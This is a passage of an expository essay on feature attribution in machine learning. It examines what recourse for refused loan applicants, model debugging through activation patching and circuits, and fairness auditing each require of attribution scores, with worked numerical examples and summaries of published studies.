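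Their theorem holds for any reach above zero and any threshold. The utility must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change. There must be a starting output at which the person is dissatisfied and another output that would satisfy them. The possible inputs must include a straight line, longer than the reach, along which the person may move freely. Under these conditions, some continuous model has no attribution method that is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

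Even in a simple model with one feature, f(x) = x², the direction a person should move can depend on where they start. Suppose the person wants to raise the output by at least 0.25 and can move x by at most 1. Moving a full unit to the right raises the output by (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1, which is enough if x is at least −0.375. Moving a full unit to the left raises it by 1 − 2x, which is enough if x is at most 0.375. Both directions work between −0.375 and 0.375, but only left works below that range and only right works above it.

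A recourse-sensitive score must therefore be negative below −0.375 and positive above 0.375. If the score is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in the middle range. A score of zero gives no direction to move in, but everyone in the middle range has something they could do, so no continuous score can be right for all of them.

The theorem guarantees at least one failure, but methods can fail much more often. On this model, SmoothGrad's score is 2x, which points in a useful direction everywhere except at x = 0. A rule that gives −1 below zero and +1 from zero upwards helps everyone, but two people at −0.001 and 0.001 get opposite advice. Any complete attribution does far worse. With only one feature, a complete score must equal the output minus the output at the reference, so with a reference of 0 both the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give x². For a person at −2 the score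 is 4, which is correct as credit because the output is 4 higher than at the reference. Read as a direction, the positive score means moving right, where every point within reach has a lower output. This advice is wrong for everyone below −0.375.

Opposite advice is less troubling than useless advice. Both people near zero can succeed by following the advice they get, even if the difference would puzzle them. Fokkema and colleagues also put recourse first if one of the two properties must be given up. They expect the conflict to be common, because it arises on any line where the stretch from which moving left works only partly overlaps the stretch from which moving right works. Adding a quadratic feature to a linear model can be enough to cause it, and they expect it with decision trees and neural networks too.

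### Ways around the theorem

One solution is to restrict the model. Suppose the decision is yes or no and the person may change the input in any way. If the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved, each refused input has exactly one nearest approved input. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the direction to this point is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Linear models meet the convexity condition.

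But requiring the approved region to be convex usually rules out models with separate routes to approval. For example, a bank might approve anyone whose savings or income is at least 10, in some common unit. It would approve savings of 10 with income of 8, and savings of 8 with income of 10, but refuse an applicant halfway between them, with 9 of each. An applicant with 8 of each could succeed by adding 2 to either. With slightly more savings, this applicant would reach the nearest approved input by raising only savings, and with slightly more income, by raising only income. The bank could remove this jump between features by abolishing one of the routes, but it would be strange to do that just to make explanations tidier.

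Fokkema and colleagues warn against accepting the jumps, even though in this yes-or-no setting the inputs with more than one nearest approved point take up no volume in the input space. Every jump has a whole neighbourhood of people around it, each of whom can find someone similar with a very different explanation.

A more appealing solution is to give people a set of directions. In the x² example, someone at −1 gets "left", someone at 0 gets "left or right", and someone at 1 gets "right". People with nearby values then always share an option, although the list can still shorten abruptly, from two entries at 0.375 to one at 0.376. The drawback is that the explanation no longer consists of one score per feature. With many features, the set of useful directions can be infinite, so someone has to decide which to show.

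Fokkema and colleagues also suggest explaining a model using more abstract features in which the model is linear. For the railway portrait, "increase the contrast" would be more stable advice than a score for every pixel, though the applicant would still have to work out whether to change the lighting or the wall.

### Responsiveness scores

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, drop the direction altogether and score a feature by how often changing it works. For feature j and a refused applicant x, the responsiveness score is

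μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

where Aⱼ(x) contains every feasible change to feature j, along with any effects on other features, and each change is equally likely. In one of their examples, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or to none leads to approval, but cutting them to one does not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor works, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

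Calculating a responsiveness score means running the model on every altered input the applicant can reach, or on a sample of them. The score is therefore a summary of direct tests, presented as an attribution.

Cheon and colleagues tested the scores on three public lending datasets (heloc, german and givemecredit) with three types of model. Each refused applicant received an explanation naming up to four features, because American guidance treats more than four reasons as unlikely to help. The comparison included SHAP, LIME and an "action-aware" variant of each, which gives a score of zero to any feature that nobody can change.

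On the heloc dataset, which has 5,842 applicants and 43 features, a logistic regression (a linear model with its output converted to a probability) refused 56.1% of applicants. Of those refused, 41.0% could obtain approval by changing one feature, and 36.8% needed to change two or more together. No feasible change would have got the other 22.2% approved, so no explanation could have given them recourse, though one might still have helped them spot an error in their data or contest the decision.

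This share depends heavily on the model and the data. It was 53.1% on heloc for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 0.2% on givemecredit for a random forest. Cheon and colleagues imposed only indisputable constraints, such as that age can't fall, so the true shares of people without recourse may be higher. Careful modelling can also leave people without recourse. In one of their small examples, the most accurate model approves younger applicants with enough savings and refuses everyone aged 60 or over, regardless of savings.

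For the heloc logistic regression, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations named no feature that could bring approval on its own. The action-aware variants reduced these figures to 70.3% and 76.8%. These numbers make the methods look worse than they are, because 59.0% of the refused applicants had no such feature. An explanation that names both features an applicant needs to change together is useful, but it counts as a failure here. A fairer comparison covers only the applicants who could gain approval by changing one feature. The following shares are calculated from Cheon and colleagues' published results for logistic regression.

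| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Action-aware LIME | Action-aware SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 18% | 55% | 57% | 72% |
| german | 11% | 0% | 55% | 47% |
| givemecredit | 48% | 73% | 61% | 92% |

*Share of applicants with a single-feature route to approval whose explanation named at least one such feature*

Removing unchangeable features helps a good deal, but it still leaves many applicants without a useful reason. A feature can contribute a lot to a refusal even when no change to it would reverse the decision, as we would expect from Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem. Responsiveness scores reach 100% on this measure, but only because it tests for the property they calculate. The experiment shows that how much a feature contributed to a refusal can be a very poor guide to reversing it, but not that applicants who received responsiveness scores went on to get loans.

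A list of responsive features can mislead too. When Cheon and colleagues kept the continuous values in givemecredit, they found an applicant using 99% of their available credit who would have been approved at 66%, denied at 55%, and approved again below about 50%. An applicant who is told only "credit utilisation" could reduce it a lot and still be denied. Fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME explanations in this experiment named even one feature that could bring approval on its own, would still do so for any change beyond some threshold, and had to move in the direction people would expect.

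The score also depends on how far the list of feasible changes extends. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000, income can only rise, and the bank approves anyone earning at least 50,000. If the feasible incomes go up to 60,000, half of them lead to approval and the score is 1/2. If they go up to 140,000, the score is 0.9, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Adding the higher incomes probably doesn't help an applicant who can't raise their income by 10,000.

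When every feature scores zero, the applicant may have no route to approval or may need to change several features together. The fraud flag is an example of the second case, because clearing either sign alone has no effect. Cheon and colleagues would report the first case to the developers or a regulator, and in the second they would tell applicants that features can't be considered separately.

### A better decision or a better outcome

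Another applicant in the givemecredit experiment had a monthly income of 4,100. A change in income would have led to approval only if the applicant earned at least 581 less. This is recourse by the definitions above, because the feature can change and the decision changes with it, but few people would expect a lower income to make the applicant more likely to repay.

People don't change features one at a time, and a change that alters the model's output may not alter the outcome the model is meant to predict.

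Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues work on the first. In their approach, which Fokkema and colleagues summarise, people can change their features only by taking actions, and a causal model describes how each action affects the features. The approach then limits what people can do by how demanding the actions are, instead of by the distance between one input and another.

When one feature affects another, the advice can change even for a linear model. Suppose a bank adds income to savings and requires a total of 100, and an applicant has an income of 60 and savings of 20. With savings held fixed, the applicant needs 20 more in income. If a quarter of any extra income goes into savings, 16 more is enough, because savings then rise by 4. An attribution based only on the bank's formula can't include this effect, because the formula doesn't describe how the applicant's income affects their savings.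 Cheon and colleagues can include such effects in their scores, but they concede that causal assumptions about an individual are difficult to check.

Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup address the second problem with what they call improvement-focused recourse, in which recommendations should improve the real outcome as well as the decision. In an invented case, a bank's model uses the number of days an applicant was overdrawn, which predicts default because people with little savings are overdrawn more often. One applicant builds up savings and stops going overdrawn. Another moves some bills to an account that the bank can't see. The features and the model's output change in the same way for both, but only the first applicant has become more likely to repay.

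No score computed from the model's inputs and outputs can distinguish the two applicants, because the model receives the same numbers for both. Telling them apart requires a causal model that includes repayment. The difference matters to the bank because if enough applicants move their bills, overdrawn days will stop predicting default and the bank will have to change the model, which could make the old advice useless.

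Insisting that recourse improve creditworthiness also disadvantages some applicants. The model will have misjudged some people who would have repaid anyway. They are already creditworthy, so they need a different decision rather than advice on how to improve.

### American refusal notices

Recourse is only one purpose of the American refusal notice. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the notice rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the principal reasons must accurately describe factors that the creditor actually considered. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, notes that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

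But the creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. This may be harmless, since most people would guess the direction correctly, but the applicant who had to earn less would have guessed wrong from a notice that said only "income".

The commentary also allows the creditor to compare the applicant with all applicants, rather than with people who only just passed, or to use any other method that gives substantially similar results. In both comparisons, the creditor picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the group's average. The two comparisons can pick different factors. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for length of residence and 20 for credit history. If people who only just passed average 30 and 35, the applicant's larger shortfall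 is in credit history, at 15 points against 10. If all applicants average 40 and 38, the larger shortfall is in length of residence, at 20 points against 18. Neither comparison accounts for whether the applicant can change the factor or whether changing it would lead to approval.

A bank can't solve this by replacing its current reasons with responsiveness scores, although Cheon and colleagues present their method as a substitute for SHAP and LIME in complying with such rules. The commentary forbids a creditor to leave out a principal reason, and a list of responsive features would always leave out age. The list would also be blank for the 59.0% of refused heloc applicants who could not get approved by changing a single feature. A bank could satisfy both aims by giving two lists, one of the reasons for the refusal and one of the changes that would reverse it.

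The notice rule remains in force, but the CFPB has withdrawn guidance on applying it to complex models. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices withdrawn on 12 May 2025, one of them about decisions based on complex algorithms. In the other, the CFPB had told creditors who use AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if it did not include the specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. The commentary still requires accuracy, so banks still may not choose the closest reason on the checklist if it is inaccurate.

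The CFPB also amended the wider regulation in April 2026. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), the main changes concern policies that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes, not refusal notices. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* reports that the amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 despite a pending lawsuit.

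According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This helps people whose records are wrong, and it doesn't require the bank to rank anything. Someone whose record is accurate would learn what data the AI used, but not what to change.

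### What remains open once the use is recourse

Specifying recourse as the purpose rules out many explanations, including the even scores for the railway portrait and the advice that a person at −2 should move right. It still leaves several decisions to whoever writes the explanation.

The reach is one of them, and it can determine whether the impossibility theorem applies to a model. If the reach in the x² example falls from 1 to 0.4 and the required gain stays at 0.25, moving left works only at or below −0.1125, and moving right only at or above 0.1125. SmoothGrad's score of 2x is then both continuous and recourse sensitive, because it is zero only at x = 0, where neither move achieves the required gain. The conflict disappears because people between the two thresholds have lost the options they had, which leaves them no better off.

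The difficulty of a change matters even when the change is feasible. To find the nearest approved input, someone has to decide how many months of credit history are equivalent to a thousand dollars of savings. Fokkema and colleagues use ordinary distance for simplicity, and the basic responsiveness score counts all feasible changes equally. Applicants know more than the bank about which changes are hard for them, and two applicants with identical features may need different advice.

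Someone must also decide which actions to permit. With logistic regression on the HELOC dataset, 41.0% of refused applicants have recourse if they can change only one feature, and 77.8% have it if they can change several. Recourse can be defined to include or exclude changes that would not make repayment more likely. Excluding them would presumably reduce both figures.

Two actions can still be equally good. The applicant with savings of 8 and income of 8 needs 2 more of either. Suppose the applicant can move at most 2.5, measured as straight-line distance. Either recommendation is then correct, and the bank could choose between them at random. But it can't recommend raising both equally. Adding 1 to each still leads to a refusal, and adding 2 to each means moving a distance of about 2.8, which is too far. The bank's rule treats savings and income alike, so if they also have equal values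 in the reference, the symmetry axiom requires equal scores. In that case, any attribution that satisfies the axiom fails to provide recourse for this applicant.

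## What debugging requires of an attribution

Someone seeking recourse takes the bank's model as it is and changes the inputs, but an engineer debugging the model has to change the model itself, because customers will keep arriving with the same features. The engineer therefore needs an explanation that predicts what a change inside the model will do.

N1 computes the fraud flag as a + ReLU(b − a), and N2 computes it as b + ReLU(a − b). Suppose sign a has become unreliable, perhaps because a supplier changed how it records addresses, and the engineer decides to delete the term that lets sign a raise the flag. In N1 this term is a itself, and in N2 it is ReLU(a − b).

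| Customer's signs (a, b) | Flag before the repair | Flag in N1 afterwards | Flag in N2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The repair works in N2, whose output now depends only on b. In N1, the engineer has deleted the connection through which a raised the flag but kept the one through which a counteracts b. This leaves ReLU(b − a), so a customer with both signs, presumably the most suspicious kind, no longer gets a flag.

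Disconnecting a everywhere would have been safer. For a customer with both signs, the flag then stays on in both networks. In N1 it stays on because the path from b takes over, with the ReLU now outputting 1 instead of 0, while in N2 b was already supplying the whole flag. The two networks behave identically when someone removes an input and differ only when someone changes their internal connections, so an engineer making a repair at the inputs doesn't need to know which network it is. But some faults can't be repaired at the inputs. For example, nobody can fix a language model's arithmetic by deleting words from other people's prompts.

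### Implementation invariance

Many attribution methods can't show this difference, and their designers meant it that way. These methods satisfy the axiom that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call implementation invariance. For two networks F and G and an attribution method φ, it means:

if F(x) = G(x) for every x, then φ(F, x) = φ(G, x) for every x

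N1 and N2 have the same scores, so an engineer who has only the scores can't tell which network produced them.

There are good arguments for the axiom. People usually understand attribution as dividing the credit or blame for an output among the inputs, and this definition doesn't mention how the network is built. Networks also often have more parameters than they need, so two different settings can compute the same function, and the random starting weights can determine which one training reaches. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan think it undesirable for attributions to differ for such arbitrary reasons. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly warns that, without the axiom, scores may reflect unimportant parts of a model's structure instead of its decisions. Researchers still treat the axiom as standard, for example in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026).

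The original paper illustrates the axiom with two small networks:

f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The networks f and g compute the same function, and both output 1 at the input (3, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, because it calculates a ratio of changes at each layer and multiplies the ratios together, so its result depends on how the layers divide the calculation. f subtracts the 1 in its second layer, while g subtracts it in its first. This difference is irrelevant to a customer, but it can help an engineer who wants to change the 1 to a 2 find which layer to edit.

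For recourse the axiom is right, since an applicant's options depend only on the function and are the same under N1 and N2. For the repair in the table above, it rules out the information the engineer needs. A defender could reasonably answer that engineers should use another tool for the inside of a network and keep feature attribution for inputs, but would then be conceding that the implementation matters for some questions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which takes the axiom as given, notes that methods depending on the implementation are possible.

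Scores that satisfy the axiom can still help an engineer notice a fault. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms, which was surprising because a chemist would expect an atom's neighbours to matter. The team had to examine the architecture to find the cause, and saw that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of pairs of atoms. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the method does not address the logic a network employs.

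### Cutting one connection at a time

In activation patching, the engineer runs the model on one input and records its internal values, then runs it on another input and swaps in one of the recorded values to see how the output changes. Swapping the value on a single connection, while every other connection keeps its own, gives the contribution of one path. For the fraud flag at (1, 1), with recorded values from (0, 0), this means setting connections to zero.

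| What the engineer sets to 0 | Output of N1 | Output of N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from a | 1 | 1 |
| Everything from b | 1 | 1 |
| Only the connection from a to the output | 0 | no such connection |
| Only the connection from a to the ReLU | 2 | 1 |
| Only the connection from b to the output | no such connection | 0 |
| Only the connection from b to the ReLU | 1 | 2 |

The top two rows show ordinary ablation, which gives each sign a score of 0 in both networks. The other rows distinguish N1 from N2. In N1, a adds 1 directly and subtracts 1 by suppressing the ReLU, so its score of 0 is 1 − 1. In N2, a has one connection, and cutting it changes nothing. An engineer with this table would have known not to delete only the direct connection from a in N1.

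Researchers use patching to look for circuits, the parts of a language model that produce its behaviour on some task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of patching. Noising starts from the ordinary run and replaces internal values with values from a corrupted input, while denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores the ordinary values. The fraud flag is an OR of two signs, so noising one sign alone leaves the flag at 1, and noising finds neither sign. Restoring one sign alone raises the flag from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both. For the two-switch alarm, which is an AND, noising finds both switches and denoising finds neither.

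Chen and colleagues prove that noising cannot recover all the branches of an OR, and denoising cannot recover all the branches of an AND. They therefore run both and compare. A connection that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, a connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND, and one that both find simply adds its contribution to the others. Most existing methods rely on noising, which is a problem for debugging because, in these experiments, ORs typically joined backup paths for the same function. An engineer who removed the one path that a noising method had found would see the faulty behaviour continue through the other. (Patching the inputs both ways would classify N1 and N2 alike as ORs. It takes the cuts to single connections to tell them apart.)

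Large models compensate when a component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that knocking out one attention layer, which moves information between words, causes another to increase its effect and compensate. It raised the question of whether the responsible component is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the one that steps in. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect and noisy compensation after the removal of single attention heads, the parallel units within such a layer, across the whole range of text used in pretraining.

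*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition between components seen in "self-repair" is a standing coupling, already present in the intact model, rather than a reaction to damage. N1 is a small example of such a coupling. In the intact network, a suppresses the ReLU, so removing a raises the ReLU's output. If this also happens in language models, an engineer who looks for a component that detects the damage won't find one, and would do better to measure which components suppress others before removing any. The question in *The Hydra Effect* then has two answers, depending on whether the engineer wants to know what produces the output now or what will produce it after the repair.

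### Suppressor variables

An engineer who knows every connection in a model still needs to know something about the data. Haufe and colleagues argue this with a linear model, where the main attribution rules agree. The model predicts Y from two features. X₂ is unrelated to Y, but it contaminates the only informative measurement, X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model is X₁ + X₂, which equals Y.

Suppose Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so X₁ = −2 and the output is −2 + 3 = 1. If the engineer sets X₂ to 0 and leaves X₁ alone, the output falls to −2, so ablation gives X₂ a score of 3, as does the Shapley value with a reference of zero. Yet the output carries no information about X₂, because it always equals Y, which is independent of X₂. If X₂ had really been 0 and Y still 1, X₁ would have been 1 and the output would still have been 1. Ablation removes X₂ but keeps its contamination of X₁, whereas a real change in X₂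 would also have changed X₁.

X₂ is a suppressor variable, which the model uses only to correct X₁. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A physician who saw a high score for age might conclude that the model had wrongly linked age to the disease and ask the developers to remove age, which would leave the reading uncorrected. In the numerical example, if Y and X₂ have equal variance, the best linear model without X₂ explains only half of the variance in Y, whereas the original model explains all of it.

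You can't tell from the weights alone which role a feature plays. If X₁ and X₂ were independent measurements that each carried part of the information about Y, weights of 1 and 1 would mean that the model was adding up evidence. So Haufe and colleagues argue that debugging requires facts about the data as well as the model. They propose a minimum condition, the statistical association property, under which a feature may receive a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and common versions of Shapley values all fail it. Ablation tests don't expose the failure, because removing X₂ makes the predictions worse and a method that gives X₂ a high score is therefore judged faithful.

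The model does use X₂. If the sensor for X₂ breaks and reads 0, the model will output −2 instead of 1, and an engineer investigating that failure needs the score of 3. Haufe and colleagues describe a developer who wants to drop unused features, and that developer also needs a score other than 0. A method that meets Haufe and colleagues' condition gives X₂ a score of 0. That score is also correct, but it concerns a different fault and does not show that the model depends on the sensor.

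The condition also has trouble with interactions. Let Y be 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with Y, but together they determine it. Read literally, the condition would rule out giving either coin a score, even though neither is a suppressor and the model has learned the correct rule. The condition works better as a check on individual features than as a definition of what matters to a model.

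### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

People also hope that attributions will reveal faults the engineer doesn't already know about, especially shortcuts, where a model relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. In the best-known success, from 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars and saw that it highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than the other.

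In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether an engineer could make such a discovery without knowing what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal, either a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, in one class of the training images. To check that a network had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images without it and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

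When the tag was in the image, the four attribution methods usually highlighted it. On hand X-rays, the maps for spurious networks had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map of the tag alone. The team regards 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. But normal networks ignored the tag, and their maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61. On dog images, the scores barely differed, at 0.71 to 0.88 for spurious networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. For the plain gradient, the normal network's maps matched the tag better than the spurious network's did. None of the methods reliably detected the blur.

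An engineer who doesn't suspect tags may look only at images without them. On those images, three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for spurious and normal networks, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods did not reveal the shortcut, which is reasonable because a map of an untagged hand can't highlight a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective after all, but its test compares explanations from spurious and non-spurious models, which an engineer who has only the faulty network can't do.

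Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who were not warned about shortcuts gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps lowered their confidence, but not enough to make them reject the model. Even with a warning, people who saw the maps gave it a median of 3. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV, which scores concepts that the user names in advance.

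A larger experiment from February 2026 suggests that even the watermark discovery may have been partly luck. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and the third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog photo as more dog-like than a random cat photo, was 0.92 when the test images followed the same pattern and 0.79 when watermarks were equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the second set scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

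The team then ran five attribution methods and divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was around 2 for images with a watermark and around 1 for the same images without it, whichever training set the network had seen. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or seen it equally often in both classes explained only 2% or 3%. The highest ratios came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

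Some of these high scores on the watermark are defensible. A network trained on the evenly split set might use watermark pixels as suppressors, to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. The AUROC of networks that had never seen a watermark fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one, so the watermark did affect their output, and a high score could correctly reflect that effect.

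Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had large numbers and bright ones small, and the results are harder to defend. Networks trained on the re-encoded images classified them about as well as before. But adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area under Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, while still raising it under Deconvolution and another version of LRP. The effect also reversed under Integrated Gradients for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. The reference may be responsible for that reversal, because Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the distance from the reference. A reference of zero means black in the usual encoding but white in the reversed one, so a bright watermark is far from the reference in the first and close to it in the second.

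The same team trained networks on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In one version of the data, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. The AUROC of networks trained on that version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 once lightness stopped predicting the class. Darkness was as useful a clue as brightness, but four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of the training set. Deconvolution raised the channel's scores for both kinds of altered image only where lightness was a shortcut, which is what an engineer would want, but it had done no better than the other methods with watermarks.

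Clark and colleagues tested one type of network with default settings, and in the watermark study they used absolute values, which discard which way a pixel pushes the prediction. A watermark learned as a shortcut should push the prediction towards "dog", so signed scores might separate the cases better. For now, a highlighted patch is at most a reason to test it. Without that test, an engineer might "correct" a network that only subtracts the watermark, a change that Clark and colleagues consider unnecessary and likely to reduce accuracy.

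### Whether a network has one mechanism

An engineer who studies the mechanism directly instead of using input scores may find too many mechanisms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's own criteria single out one explanation of a given behaviour. They trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They tested two common strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that match its intermediate steps.

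Neither strategy gave a unique answer. In a network that computes exclusive or, the very simple function in the coin example, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average 535.8 interpretations, or ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons, which makes about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect minimal ways of mapping an algorithm onto the network. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and they found 3,209 circuits in a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

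N1 shows how this can happen. Suppose the bank flags a customer whenever the output exceeds 0.5, and both signs are yes-or-no. N1 outputs 0 for a customer with no signs and 1 for everyone else. If we delete the connection from a to the ReLU, what remains is a + ReLU(b), which outputs 0, 1 or 2 and flags exactly the same customers. But the full network suggests the algorithm "start with a and add b only where it is larger", while the smaller circuit suggests "count the signs and flag anyone who has any".

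Backup paths increase the number of circuits that can reproduce a behaviour. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest such circuit needs only one branch of each OR, and it can be any branch. A network with ten two-branch ORs could therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits, and two runs of the same search might return different ones. Requiring a circuit to contain every branch would remove this source of variation, but it wouldn't settle how to interpret the neurons.

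Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who wants to understand the network may feel that having 45,500 explanations is no better than having none. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to support correct predictions and successful changes, and several explanations can do so at once. The pragmatic view seems right for debugging, but a circuit that reproduces the intact network's behaviour may still not support a successful change. An engineer who trusted the smaller circuit in N1 would expect that deleting the direct connection from a leaves ReLU(b), which still flags customers with both signs. The deletion actually leaves ReLU(b − a), which doesn't flag those customers.

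The smaller circuit does not meet an early definition of a complete circuit, quoted by Chen and colleagues, which requires the circuit and the network to give similar outputs whichever part of the circuit someone knocks out. Checking this in full takes a lot of computation, since 20 connections allow more than a million combinations of cuts. Chen and colleagues, like several other teams, use a quicker test, which removes the circuit from the network and checks that performance collapses. The smaller circuit passes that test, because N1 outputs 0 for everyone without it. With little extra work, an engineer can run a better test by making the intended repair in both the circuit and a copy of the network and comparing their outputs.

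## What auditing requires of an attribution

An auditor judges whether a decision system relies on a feature it should not use, such as an applicant's sex or ethnic group. Auditors of lending or hiring systems, unlike people who test language models for safety, usually know in advance which features worry them. They want a forbidden feature's attribution score to be nonzero if the system relied on the feature and zero if the system ignored it.

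### Credit that adds up

Suppose the two warning signs in the fraud flag max(a, b) are "born abroad" and "holds a foreign passport", and the bank is not allowed to use either. For a customer with both signs, ablating one feature at a time gives each a score of 0. An auditor relying on these scores would conclude that the bank used neither feature, even though the flag depends only on those two. The Shapley value, with (0, 0) as the reference, gives each feature a score of 1/2.

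Auditors value completeness because it prevents an attribution from giving every feature a score of zero when the customer's output differs from the output at the reference. The axiom about unused features protects the bank. With a fixed reference, a feature that the model ignores gets a score of zero, so nobody can accuse the bank of using it.

Completeness doesn't guarantee that every feature the model uses gets a nonzero score in every case. Suppose a system flags customers who show exactly one of two signs. It doesn't flag a customer with both signs or a customer with neither, so the scores for the customer with both must sum to 0. Whichever sign is added first raises the output by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, so each sign's score averages 0 over the two orders. For a customer with only sign a, the score for a would be 1. An auditor therefore needs scores for many customers, not just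 the one who complained.

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model uses sign a can test this directly by changing a alone for many customers. If the model is max(a, b), removing a would clear the flag for every customer who has only that sign. The Shapley value also assigns an amount to sign a for each decision, which might help the auditor decide which decisions to review first.

But the size of an attribution can be a poor guide to which decisions would change, as it was for recourse. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) divides an applicant's features into legitimate qualifications and proxies for protected attributes, then changes the proxies to test whether each decision changes. It reports that the size of the attributions alone could not be used to identify the decisions that changed.

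### The choice of reference

Each sign's score of 1/2 depends on comparing the customer with someone who has neither sign. The auditor could instead compare the customer with the bank's customers in general. If the four combinations of signs are equally common, three quarters of customers are flagged, so the average output is 3/4 and the two scores must sum to 1/4. Whichever sign is added first raises the output from 3/4 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each sign's score is 1/8 when averaged over the two orders.

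More generally, if the signs are independent and each customer has each one with probability p, both scores are (1 − p)²/2. For the same model and customer, they are 0.405 at a bank where one customer in ten has each sign, and 0.005 at a bank where nine in ten do. The scores at the second bank are low because almost everyone there is flagged, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model hardly uses the signs.

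Even when a model treats two features alike, their scores can differ because one is more common. Suppose a model adds one point for each of two signs, and 90% of customers have the first but 10% have the second. A customer with both gets a score of 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Sundararajan and Najmi regarded such an example as a failure of symmetry. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reply that the value further from its average does contribute more to an unusual output.

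Janzing and colleagues are right if the question is why the output is unusual. An auditor who wants to know whether the model penalises one sign more heavily should instead compare scores between people. The first sign's score is 0.1 for a customer who has it and −0.9 for one who doesn't. For the second sign, the scores are 0.9 and −0.1. The gap is 1 for both signs, and in a model that adds up points it stays at 1 whichever reference is used.

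An audit needs a reference that differs from the applicant in the feature under suspicion. For recourse, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference with the applicant's own age. In an audit for age discrimination, that reference would always give age a score of 0, however heavily the model relied on it.

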